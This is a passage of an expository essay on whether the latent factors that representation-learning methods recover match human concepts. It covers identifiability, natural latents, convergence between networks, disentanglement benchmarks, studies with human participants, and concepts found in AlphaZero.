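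Joshi and colleagues favour a structuralist reading, on which science gives us knowledge of relations and not of things in themselves. They cite the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who argued that certain relations, expressed in equations, persist through scientific revolutions even when scientists change their minds about what exists. Identifiability theorems suit this view because they single out an equivalence class, and on the structuralist reading they describe only what all its members share. If factors are recovered up to order and scale, the result includes the separation of one factor from another but not the units of each factor.

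Joshi and colleagues point out that one can define ICA without hidden sources, as a search for combinations of the observed variables that are as independent as possible. For linear mixing, this definition is equivalent to the one based on hidden sources. They therefore suggest treating the assumed generating process as a precise statement of which features are interesting, such as independent ones.

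The structuralist reading avoids claiming that the recovered factors are the real ones, but it still depends on which models we allow. If we allow feedback loops, the model that uses the room temperatures and the translated model that uses their total and difference can belong to the same equivalence class, even though they have different numbers of arrows. If we forbid loops, the translated model is excluded, and having one arrow may become part of the structure. So a structuralist who says that the first room affects the second, and not the reverse, needs a reason to forbid loops, and the theorem does not provide one.

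For Joshi and colleagues, the answer depends partly on which interactions are available to the learner. They call these "affordances", the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that an environment makes possible for an agent. Two representations that behave identically under every available interaction are equivalent for the learner's purposes. For example, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can distinguish them. Similarly, if the sentiment of a text always changes together with its topic, no method can recover the two separately.

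If people adjust only the boiler, the second room always warms by 1.5 degrees for each degree the first room warms, and a learner would find a single factor, something like overall warmth. Once people start using the valve, the learner has evidence that there are two factors.

Pragmatists judge a representation by the predictions and interventions it supports. Joshi and colleagues trace this view to the philosophers William James and John Dewey, for whom two theories with the same practical consequences are equivalent, whatever they imply about what exists. A pragmatist would tell a caretaker with two heaters to use the room temperatures as variables, and a caretaker with a boiler and a valve to use the total and difference. The pragmatist would see no further question about which variables are true.

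Joshi and colleagues warn that pragmatism can become an excuse for stopping too early. Success on a convenient test supports a broader conclusion only if no rival explanation could pass the test and then fail at the real goal. The one-arrow model with the coefficient of −1/13 is such a rival, because it passes every test on ordinary days but fails when someone turns up the boiler. A pragmatist therefore needs identifiability too, at least for the predictions that matter.

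### The realist's reply

Realists can answer that two descriptions may be equally good on a given day and still need different amounts of revision when conditions change. For example, someone might speed up the fan, so that the second room gains 0.8 degrees for each degree in the first.

| Description | Fan at its old speed | Fan at its new speed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures | x₂ = 0.5x₁ + e₂ | x₂ = 0.8x₁ + e₂ |
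| Total and difference | coefficients 1/3 and −1/5 | coefficients 2/3 and −2/7 |
| Heaters' contributions | e₂ = x₂ − 0.5x₁ | e₂ = x₂ − 0.8x₁ |

One coefficient changes in the equations for the temperatures, but in the equations for the total and the difference, two coefficients change, along with the multipliers in e′ and e″. Anyone who took the total and the difference as the basic variables would have to accept as a coincidence that the two effects always change together.

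Suppose a learner has found a formula for calculating the heaters' contributions from thermal images of the rooms. At the new fan speed, the formula is wrong for the second heater, even though the heater has not changed. A formula for the temperatures would still be right, because a thermal image depends on the temperatures in the same way at any fan speed.

This is a good argument because it does not rely on what people find natural to say. The fan is a separate mechanism, and it appears as a separate part of the model when the model is written in terms of the temperatures. The argument also gives realists a use for interventions, since changing a mechanism and seeing what else has to change is an experiment. Woodward's criterion of stability supports the same conclusion.

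But other changes are simpler to describe with other variables. Suppose the building has the boiler and the valve, and a new boiler fluctuates more than the old one. The boiler acts on the total, just as the fan acts on the temperatures, so if the model uses the total and the difference, only the variance of e′ increases. If it uses the temperatures, both errors become more variable and start to rise and fall together, so the model must now include a correlation between them.

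A realist could respond by putting the boiler and valve settings, the heat each room receives, the fan and the two temperatures into one larger model. All of these are real, and each mechanism acts on the variables that suit it. That seems right as an account of the building, but it does not answer the objection to premise 2. A thermal image of the two rooms reveals only two independent numbers. While the fan runs at a constant speed, the boiler and valve settings determine the heat each room receives, the heat determines the temperatures, and we can reverse both calculations. So three pairs of real variables, at successive stages of the process, are each enough to determine the image.

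A theorem about two latent factors can identify at most one of these pairs, and which one depends on its assumptions. If the boiler and valve settings are independent and non-Gaussian, linear ICA will recover them. If the rooms have separate heaters whose outputs are independent and non-Gaussian, it will recover the heat from each. It will not recover the temperatures in either case, although stability was a reason to prefer them.

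### Why not any variables will do

This doesn't imply that every set of variables is equally good. Joshi and colleagues compare latent variables to coordinates, since Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry. A point can be described correctly in either system, but a wrong distance between two points is wrong in both. The translated model of the rooms was acceptable because it gave the right temperatures after someone turned up the boiler. The one-arrow model used the same variables but gave the wrong temperatures.

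A variable can also be unsuitable in itself because its effect is indeterminate. For example, a given level of total cholesterol can leave the risk of heart disease anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8. Under Dong's two conditions, people choose which outcome they care about according to their purposes, but whether a variable has a determinate effect on that outcome is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on their choice of vocabulary.

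*Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) analysed winds and sea surface temperatures along the equatorial Pacific. The method grouped the measurements by how wind patterns and temperature patterns were related, with no information about past climate events. Two of the resulting states were El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases that climate scientists already knew. Grouping the temperatures alone did not find El Niño, and neither did grouping winds and temperatures together while ignoring how one depends on the other.

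Asking how one thing depends on another can lead to variables that people have already named. But the researchers first chose to relate sea temperature to wind. Explaining fish stocks or shipping costs might require grouping the same temperatures differently, and those groups could be just as real.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong for most natural data. A more defensible version is that the recovered factors are one good set of variables, given certain mechanisms, interventions and purposes. This weaker premise makes the step to human concepts harder, because people may be using another good set. A learner might recover the temperatures of the two rooms, while the caretaker thinks about how warm the building is and which side is colder, without either being mistaken.

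## Reasons to expect recovered factors to match human concepts

When several sets of variables describe the same data equally well, a learner and a person could settle on different ones, but there are reasons to expect them to agree. Both have to cope with a world whose parts change separately, and some summaries of that world may be useful to any learner. There is also evidence that networks trained in different ways resemble one another and, to some extent, brains.

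### Factors that change separately

Anyone who wants to change something needs to know its causes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with some trait. Switching off one gene weakens the trait because that gene is a cause of it, but switching off the other does nothing because it only shares a cause with the trait.

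In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) build on the idea that a system consists of independent causal mechanisms, so changing one leaves the others as they were. They suggest it follows that when conditions change, usually only a few mechanisms have changed (the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis). A learner with a separate module for each mechanism would then have to relearn only a few modules, and could do so from fewer examples. Schölkopf and colleagues also note that infants understand physics in terms of objects that persist and behave consistently, which lets children reuse what they know in new tasks.

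This suggests an argument for premise 3:

1. The mechanisms of the world mostly change a few at a time.
2. People who think in terms of separately changing factors adapt faster, so evolution, learning and culture have given people concepts for those factors.
3. Theorems that rely on interventions or on differences between environments recover the same factors.

Suppose someone changes the disc program so that it draws larger discs. A learner that describes discs by centre and radius has to revise only what it knows about the radius, and people would also say that only the size had changed. The argument is attractive because it offers a reason for the learner's factors to match human concepts.

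Step 3 may not hold for methods that look for statistically independent factors, because independent mechanisms don't imply independent factors. Altitude affects temperature, so the two are dependent, even though the way air cools with height doesn't depend on where the mountains are. Such a method may return something other than altitude and temperature, just as linear ICA returned the heaters' outputs instead of the room temperatures.

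Step 2 has a more serious problem, which is that different changes favour different factors, as the faster fan and the new boiler did. Consider the meetings in an office calendar:

| What happens | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole meeting moves to a later time | changes | changes | same |
| The meeting overruns | same | changes | changes |
| The meeting starts late but ends on time | changes | same | changes |

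Any two of a meeting's start time, end time and length determine the third. If meetings often move and often overrun, start and length are the best pair of variables, because each event then changes only one of them. If meetings often overrun and often start late without their end time changing, start and end are best. If they often move and often start late in this way, end and length are best. People have words for all three variables and switch between them as needed, but a learner with two latent factors can match only two. Schölkopf and colleagues say that the right level of detail for variables depends on the tasks and on which interventions are possible. The argument that recovered factors will match human concepts therefore requires the learner's data to contain the kinds of change that matter to people.

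Where this condition holds, the argument gives reason to expect individual factors to match individual concepts. It works best for things that can vary on their own, such as an object's position or a room's temperature, and extends to some social quantities, such as a central bank's interest rate. It gives little reason to expect a separate factor for a concept like fairness, which depends on the relations among many other things.

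### Summaries that any learner would find

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed, starts from the observation that only a small summary of a physical system's details makes a difference far away. The hypothesis is that a wide range of minds, human or artificial, will learn roughly the same summaries and use them as concepts. In support, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it.

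Wentworth and Lorell also give conditions under which one learner's latent variable must be translatable into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy.** Alice can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

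Their standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions, we can estimate the temperature very precisely from either one. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the motion of the molecules in the other.

Now assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

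Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of Λ that Alice calculates from X₁ is independent of the value she calculates from X₂. But the two values always agree, which independent quantities can do only if neither varies. Alice's latent is therefore a function of Bob's. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as a latent, since X₁ satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is redundancy. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent is a function of the other.

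The result still holds with small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the same side will be in the majority both times. Someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

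This is a better reason to expect agreement than most identifiability theorems give. Those theorems compare models that share assumptions about the mixing function or the distribution of the factors, whereas Bob may use any latent that explains the connection between X₁ and X₂.

### What natural latents leave open

Natural latents do not always exist. If X₁ and X₂ are single readings from two imprecise thermometers in the same room, the room's temperature satisfies mediation, but it is not redundant because neither reading determines it. If each thermometer instead gives a thousand readings with independent errors, the two averages nearly agree, and the temperature, suitably rounded, is approximately a natural latent.

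A natural latent can also bundle several concepts together. Let X₁ and X₂ be two pictures of the same disc, which keeps its size and colour but appears at a new random position each time. Size and colour together form a natural latent, but so does any invertible function of the pair, including one whose two coordinates each mix size with colour. The shuffled code for the six sizes would also qualify. To isolate colour, we would need a different comparison, such as pictures of two discs that have only their colour in common. The choice of what to compare therefore helps determine which concept is recovered, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on that choice.

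Natural latents support a match between blocks of variables, but they support one between individual variables only when the observations have only one thing in common. Wentworth and Lorell add that even when a translation exists, the two parties have to find out which words refer to which latents.

Some abstract and social concepts fit this account fairly well. For example, either half of a novel is enough to identify its language. The language alone is not a natural latent, because the halves also share characters, a plot and a style. But Wentworth and Lorell prove that any natural latent determines everything redundant, so a natural latent for the two halves would determine the language along with these other shared features.

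Concepts that people form for a particular task match recovered factors poorly. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories such as things to take from a burning house. A passport and a cat both belong because they are important to their owner, but someone who did not know the owner could not tell this from the passport or the cat alone.

The theorem also does not establish that people's concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive reason to expect this, at least in part: a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a mind with limited room for information would benefit from using it. That is plausible for temperature, but it remains a hypothesis about people for concepts in general.

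### Convergence between networks

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons for this convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

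Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by finding each item's nearest neighbours in both and measuring what fraction the two lists shared. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks agreed more with one another. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, so more than eight neighbours in ten still differed. This is far above chance, since unrelated representations would score about 0.01 with lists of ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

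They also prove convergence for an idealised world made of discrete events, in which every kind of sensor records each event without losing information. Certain networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. In this world, such a network learns vectors whose products satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. The right-hand side depends only on how often events occur together, so it is the same for pictures and for words. As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues compared representations of colours learned from text with others learned from the pixels of photographs. Both arranged the colours in roughly the way people perceive them.

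This is some evidence of a match with people, but it isn't evidence that individual factors match. Rotating the vectors leaves every dot product unchanged, as it did with people's odd-one-out judgements.

The theorem also does not cover concepts that only one kind of data can convey. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to show in a picture. They suggest that representations will align only to the extent that their inputs share information, and found that more detailed captions improved alignment. They expect less convergence among systems built for a single narrow task.

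Language models learn from human writing, which already uses human concepts, so their agreement with people on abstract and social concepts does not show that a learner would find those concepts unaided. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in that researchers often set out to build systems that resemble people.

### Neighbours, distances and axes

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) disputed how much of the structure converges. They showed that many similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated, because wider layers produce more chance similarity and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the pictures, repeated the whole calculation, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

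Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure that compares the similarities between all items, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on shared neighbours. They conclude that networks increasingly match in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between items.

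*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once, since the measure of neighbours was local and ignored distances, while the other was global and used them. For each model, the paper links all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. This agreement also increased with model size. However, the measure is still partly local, because the shortest network always includes the link between an item and its nearest neighbour.

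When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the trend weakened. At one very strict setting, where a 1% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.37, about 5.5% of the original agreement remained. With a tolerance ten times looser, about 35% remained.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove a global trend, because it applies to the maximum over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question.

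The outcome of this dispute will not settle premise 3. Neighbours, shortest links and distances all stay the same when we rotate a representation, so these results concern the similarity of whole representations. Studies of individual neurons in artificial networks are more relevant, but their results conflict. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) used a rotation-sensitive measure and found that the axes of separately trained networks align better than chance. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that similarity between networks can disappear at the level of single neurons.

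Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise an objection that would apply even if the axes matched. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs and also, in poor light, to horses. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent the category "dog or dimly lit horse" and always be right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Finding a second network that responds the same way does not settle which it represents, because the same question arises for that network. Landau and Keren suggest studying how the rest of the network uses the state, which similarity scores do not measure.

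### Faces in the macaque brain

The best-known evidence for a match between individual factors and single neurons comes from Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They used earlier recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective brain area, made while two macaques looked at 2,100 photographs of human faces. They trained 400 β-VAEs, which are variational autoencoders with an adjustable penalty that encourages independent coordinates, on mirror images of the same photographs. They then kept the 51 most disentangled models, as ranked by a score that can be computed without knowing the true factors.

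Higgins and colleagues then measured how far each neuron's responses depended on a single model unit rather than several. As a ceiling, they used small groups of the real neurons in place of the model's units. The β-VAEs scored about as high as these groups, and higher than every alternative, including PCA, ICA, face-recognition networks and a partly hand-built face model. When they replaced the neurons' responses with random blends of them, the scores fell sharply, so the match depended on the particular axes. Across all 400 models, the correlation between disentanglement and alignment with the neurons was 0.96.

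No identifiability theorem predicts this, and ICA, which has an identifiability guarantee when mixing is linear, did worse here. The result suggests that β-VAEs and the macaque brain share some bias toward certain descriptions of a face over others.

The match was also partial, since only about a tenth of the neurons had a single unit that explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the partly hand-built model together. The photographs were cropped, grey, frontal views without strong expressions. Higgins and colleagues say the few factors the β-VAEs found do not fully describe faces.

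Premise 3 also needs evidence that people recognise the factors, because a macaque neuron is not a human concept. Higgins and colleagues showed 300 people how faces changed as each of 11 units varied, and asked them to choose from 17 labels. On average, 32.1% chose the most popular label for a unit, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across units. People therefore recognised some of the factors, but for most units they did not agree on one name.

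Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, used a similar model to study brain scans of four people who had each seen about 8,000 faces. They inspected the model's 24 dimensions themselves and agreed on labels for 16. Three dimensions were all labelled "hair" and one combined lighting with the width of the face, so the labels did not match the dimensions one-to-one. The model predicted activity in two face-selective areas about as well as an ordinary variational autoencoder did. This result cannot be evidence for either model's axes over the other's, because the predictions were weighted sums of all the dimensions, and changing the weights can compensate for any rotation.

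Faces are a favourable case, since many of their features vary separately and people pay close attention to them. Even so, the labels in the macaque study included "gender" and "ethnicity", which are partly social concepts. A model given only photographs can capture only their visible aspects. For some units, people's answers were split between "gender" and "hair length".

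## Evidence from benchmarks and from studies with people

The true factors behind a photograph of a face are unknown, so Higgins and colleagues had to compare their model with neurons and with people's labels. Researchers who want to check directly whether a model recovers the true factors mostly use synthetic pictures, because they know which factors were used to generate them.

### How benchmarks score recovery

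The designers of such a dataset choose a few properties, vary them, and store their values with each image. dSprites, the dataset of simple white shapes, varies five properties. A learner trains without these values, and the researchers then compare its coordinates with the stored values.

The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between every true factor and every learned coordinate. They pair each factor with a different coordinate so that the correlations, ignoring their signs, add up to as much as possible. The score is the average over the D pairs:

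MCC = (1/D) Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|.

Suppose a learner of the disc pictures produces these correlations:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Size | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.90 |
| Colour | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The best pairing matches position with coordinate 2, size with 3 and colour with 1, so the MCC is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.70)/3 = 0.85.

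The MCC ignores order, sign and units, as it should, but it does not quite measure recovery up to element-wise transformation, because Pearson correlation only measures straight-line relationships. If the radius varies evenly from zero upwards, a coordinate that gives the area still has a correlation of 0.97 with it. The shuffled code for six sizes scores only 0.09, although it loses no information and mixes no factors. Rotating two independent factors of equal variance by 45 degrees mixes them completely but scores 0.71, because each new coordinate has that correlation with each factor. An MCC in the middle of the range is therefore hard to interpret.

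Researchers often also report R², the share of the variance in the true factors that a regression can predict from the learned coordinates. A high R² with a low MCC usually means that the coordinates retain the information but mix the factors.

### Scores on CausalVerse

Chen and colleagues list earlier benchmarks for causal representation learning, and none of those with known factors has more than ten factors. Their own benchmark has 3 to 129 factors per scene. It contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of people in rooms, simple physics, robots and traffic. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* later reported more results on two of the benchmark's scenes.

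| Data | What the researchers compared | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three image scenes (average) | a network trained with the correct answers | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three image scenes (average) | four methods without the answers | 0.26–0.58 | 0.32–0.97 |
| Two video scenes | five methods without the answers | 0.17–0.25 | 0.49–0.65 |
| One image scene, 7 factors | one method with six training tasks | 0.38–0.62 | 0.88–0.94 |
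| One video scene, 57 factors | one method with six training tasks | 0.08–0.36 | 0.69–0.92 |

The first row shows that the images contain the information. In most of the other rows, the learners kept much of this information but did not separate the factors.

These results do not contradict the identifiability theorems, because Chen and colleagues deliberately used data that violated some of the methods' assumptions. For example, the method with the best average MCC on images needs more than twice as many environments as there are factors that vary between environments, but it was given only four. When they generated a new scene with enough environments, the method's MCC clearly improved. Two of the other methods aim only to recover blocks, so a low MCC does not mean they failed.

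The last two rows are more troubling for anyone who wants to rely on a theorem. The researchers kept the causal constraint fixed and changed only what the network had to predict, such as the next frame or a hidden part of the image. On video, this change alone raised the MCC from 0.08 to 0.36.

### Why a high score is weak evidence about meaning

If a future method scored 0.99 without being given the answers, its coordinates would match the designers' list of factors. But Chen and colleagues drew up that list using "human domain expertise", and it contains variables such as pose, clothing, mass and position. These factors had names before anyone trained a model on the images, as did the factors in the datasets of Locatello and colleagues' 2019 experiments. Premise 3 is therefore true of these datasets by design. A high score would be good evidence that the method recovers the generating factors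 of data like these, but it could not show that recovered factors have names when nobody chose them for having names.

A dataset could separate the two questions if its program took inputs that people do not name. For example, the program could draw coloured discs from independent values for the left and right edges, with equal spread. Viewers would presumably still describe the discs by position and size. A learner that returned the edges would score 1 on those two factors, while one that returned centre and radius would score only 0.71, even though its coordinates are closer to viewers' descriptions. Gamella and colleagues' light tunnel is close to such a dataset because its inputs include filter angles.

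Evaluations that use labels instead of people have the same limitation. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) introduces a procedure that automatically matches groups of coordinates to factors such as age or hair colour. One version trains a classifier on the dataset's labels. Another swaps coordinates between two examples and uses a pretrained network to detect which factor changed. This saves a lot of work but can only find factors that somebody has already labelled. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) compares disentanglement with interpretability in five models on four datasets, but measures interpretability with feature-attribution algorithms instead of asking users.

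In *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data*, Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2024) surveyed a neighbouring field, which looks for causal relations among variables that researchers have already chosen. They criticise evaluation "only on simple synthetic toy datasets" in their abstract, but of the 167 conference papers they counted from 2019 to 2024, just 20% used only purely synthetic data and 62% used some real data. However, 35% of the papers with real data relied on a single biological dataset, whose supposedly true causal graph varies between studies. They also point out that many synthetic datasets come from exactly the kind of model that the method being tested fits, and that in some of them sorting the variables by variance is enough to recover the causal order.

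One of the field's common assumptions they list is that the variables are appropriate for the problem. Methods that learn latent factors have to find the variables themselves, so whether those variables are appropriate is still in question.

### A dot in a square and a dot in a circle

How designers sample their images can also change which factors look like the true ones. Suppose each image shows a small round dot, equally likely to be anywhere in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The dot's horizontal position x and vertical position y are independent, because the density throughout the square, 1/4, is the product of their separate densities, 1/2 each. But distances above 1 from the centre occur only towards the corners, so the dot's distance r and angle θ from the centre are dependent.

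Now suppose the dot is equally likely to be anywhere in a circle of radius 1. The density of positions is 1/π. Rings further from the centre have more area, so in terms of distance and angle the density is

p(r, θ) = r/π = 2r · 1/(2π).

This is a product of a function of r and a function of θ, so distance and angle are independent. Horizontal and vertical position are no longer independent. When x is 0, y can be anything from −1 to 1, but when x is 0.9, y has to lie between −0.44 and 0.44.

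A method that looks for independent factors therefore has a reason to return x and y for the square, and distance r and angle θ for the circle. People would still describe the dot in the circle as left or right, high or low. A darts player might prefer distance and angle, but because of how darts is scored, not where the darts tend to land. If the circular dataset stored r and θ as the true factors, with θ measured from the horizontal, a learner that returned exactly x and y would get an MCC of only 0.37.

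Independence alone does not determine either pair. In the circle, x is also independent of y/√(1 − x²), the dot's height as a fraction of the height available at that x. In the square, the angle is independent of the dot's distance as a fraction of the border's distance in that direction. Both are versions of Darmois's construction.

An extra assumption, orthogonality, can exclude these rivals. It requires the two factors in a pair to change the picture in perpendicular directions. For a round dot, moving left or right and moving up or down meet this condition, as do moving outwards and moving around the centre, but the two rival pairs do not. Independence then selects one of the two familiar pairs, depending on whether the designers sampled the dot's positions from a square or a circle.

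### Spotting the word that does not belong

Researchers can also find out whether people understand latent factors by asking them. An early study did this for topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) noted that users of these models typically assumed the topics were meaningful, and tested that assumption in large user studies.

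Mayhew (2013) describes the procedure in lecture slides that share the paper's title. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compared three kinds of topic model. In the word intrusion task, they took the five most probable words of a topic, added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and shuffled all six. For example, someone might see "violin, choir, mortgage, tempo, orchestra, piano" and pick out "mortgage". If the top words have nothing obvious in common, people have to guess, with a one-in-six chance of being right. A topic's score is the proportion of people who find the intruder.

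Chang and colleagues found that topic models that predicted unseen text better could have less meaningful topics. Identifiability theory makes this less surprising, since models with quite different topics can predict text equally well.

Word intrusion measures whether readers see a topic's words as belonging together, not whether the topic played any part in producing the documents. A list of five musical words would pass even if someone wrote it without looking at any data. The task also treats each topic separately, so a model could do well with many nearly identical topics. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) therefore adds a task that tests whether people can recognise a set of words as a mixture of topics. It also notes that researchers have rarely, if ever, tried word intrusion on specialised text, where readers' expertise would presumably matter more.

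In a second task, Chang and colleagues asked people to find the intruder, a topic that did not belong to a document. The score compares the probability the model gave the intruder with the probability it gave the topic people chose. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) pointed out that a model can score well just by giving all topics nearly the same probability, because the two probabilities are then close whichever topic people choose.

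### Rebuilding an image with dials

Ross and colleagues designed a task closer to Marconato and colleagues' picture of a person turning knobs. A participant sees a starting image, a target image and one control for each latent dimension. Moving a control immediately changes the starting image, and the participant tries to make it match the target. Participants can do this by trial and error, but someone who knows what each control does should be faster.

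In the first large study, 30 of the 90 online participants did this task, 15 on each of two datasets, dSprites and Sinelines. Each Sinelines curve is the sum of a straight line and a wave, with five factors: the line's slope and height, and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. Each person worked with three models. One had the true factors as its controls, and the others were a variational autoencoder and an ordinary autoencoder, which has no penalty to encourage independent coordinates. People could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds.

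| Dataset | Model | Disentanglement score (0 to 1) | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Ordinary autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Ordinary autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

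People did better with more disentangled models on both datasets, which gives premise 3 some support. But they found one of the two variational autoencoders much harder than the other, even though both had the same disentanglement score. Ross and colleagues also watched three people think aloud while doing the tasks, which suggested a reason for the difference. On Sinelines, one control changed the slope and another the height. On dSprites, two controls moved the object diagonally along curved paths, and the participant who used them found this confusing. Horizontal and vertical position are independent in dSprites, as they are for the dot in the square, but the model still mixed them.

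The second large study used handwritten digits, whose generating factors nobody knows. Each of 105 people worked with one model. With five dimensions, they matched 38% of targets using the ordinary autoencoder, 40% using the variational one, and about 62% using a variant with a stronger pressure towards independence. The best result, 73%, came from a model that had a control for choosing the digit, a factor it learned from labels people had given to some of the training images.

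Ten other participants thought aloud and could label the controls if they wished. Few could label the ordinary autoencoder's controls, but several independently gave the same labels to controls of the model trained with digits. One participant understood what some controls did but said "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

The result depends on the task. Ross and colleagues also asked people to judge from a single image whether one dimension was low, medium or high, with other images as a guide. This task did not clearly separate the models. In one version on Sinelines, people were right 81% of the time with the ordinary autoencoder and 65% with the true factors, partly because a wave with a phase near zero looks almost the same as one with a phase near a full turn, which makes "low" and "high" hard to tell apart. Participants also said they could match images without trying to understand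 the dimensions.

Another limit is that the researchers in the digit study excluded people who matched no targets. This removed 58% of those who used a ten-dimensional ordinary autoencoder but 12% of those who used the ten-dimensional model trained with digits, so the real gap was probably wider than reported. Eight of the ten people who thought aloud said that the agreement percentage on the screen did not reflect how similar the images looked. Ross and colleagues also doubt that people could handle a hundred controls at once, unless only a few mattered at a time.

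Ross and colleagues assumed that the true factors of the synthetic data were understandable. Their study is good evidence that mixing familiar factors makes a model harder to use, but it does not test whether people would understand an unfamiliar factor that a model had recovered without mixing it with others.

Testing models with hundreds of features requires other tasks. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, and labels their features with words such as "printer" and "grandfather". In one of three small user studies, 23 people each saw eight images. For each image, they rated which of two lists of five concepts, produced by different methods, they preferred. This is a reasonable way to compare explanations, but a person may prefer a list because its words fit the image, whether or not the features respond to those things in general. The same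 question applies to features of language models.

### Chess concepts without names

People may be able to learn a recovered factor even if it has no name. The best evidence comes from chess and AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's internal activity, even though it was trained without human games. This gives some support to the idea that different learners find the same distinctions. But predicting a concept from the activity of a whole layer does not show that the network has a separate factor for it. The overlap with human concepts may also shrink in the deeper layers, where a network does its most advanced work. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and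 colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level, and detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people do not yet have. They represent a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations from a position. For each concept, the researchers compared a continuation it chose with worse ones it rejected, and found the sparsest v for which

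v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where zₜ⁺ is the network's activity in the chosen line and zₜ⁻ its activity in a rejected one. For concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids, the inequality is reversed.

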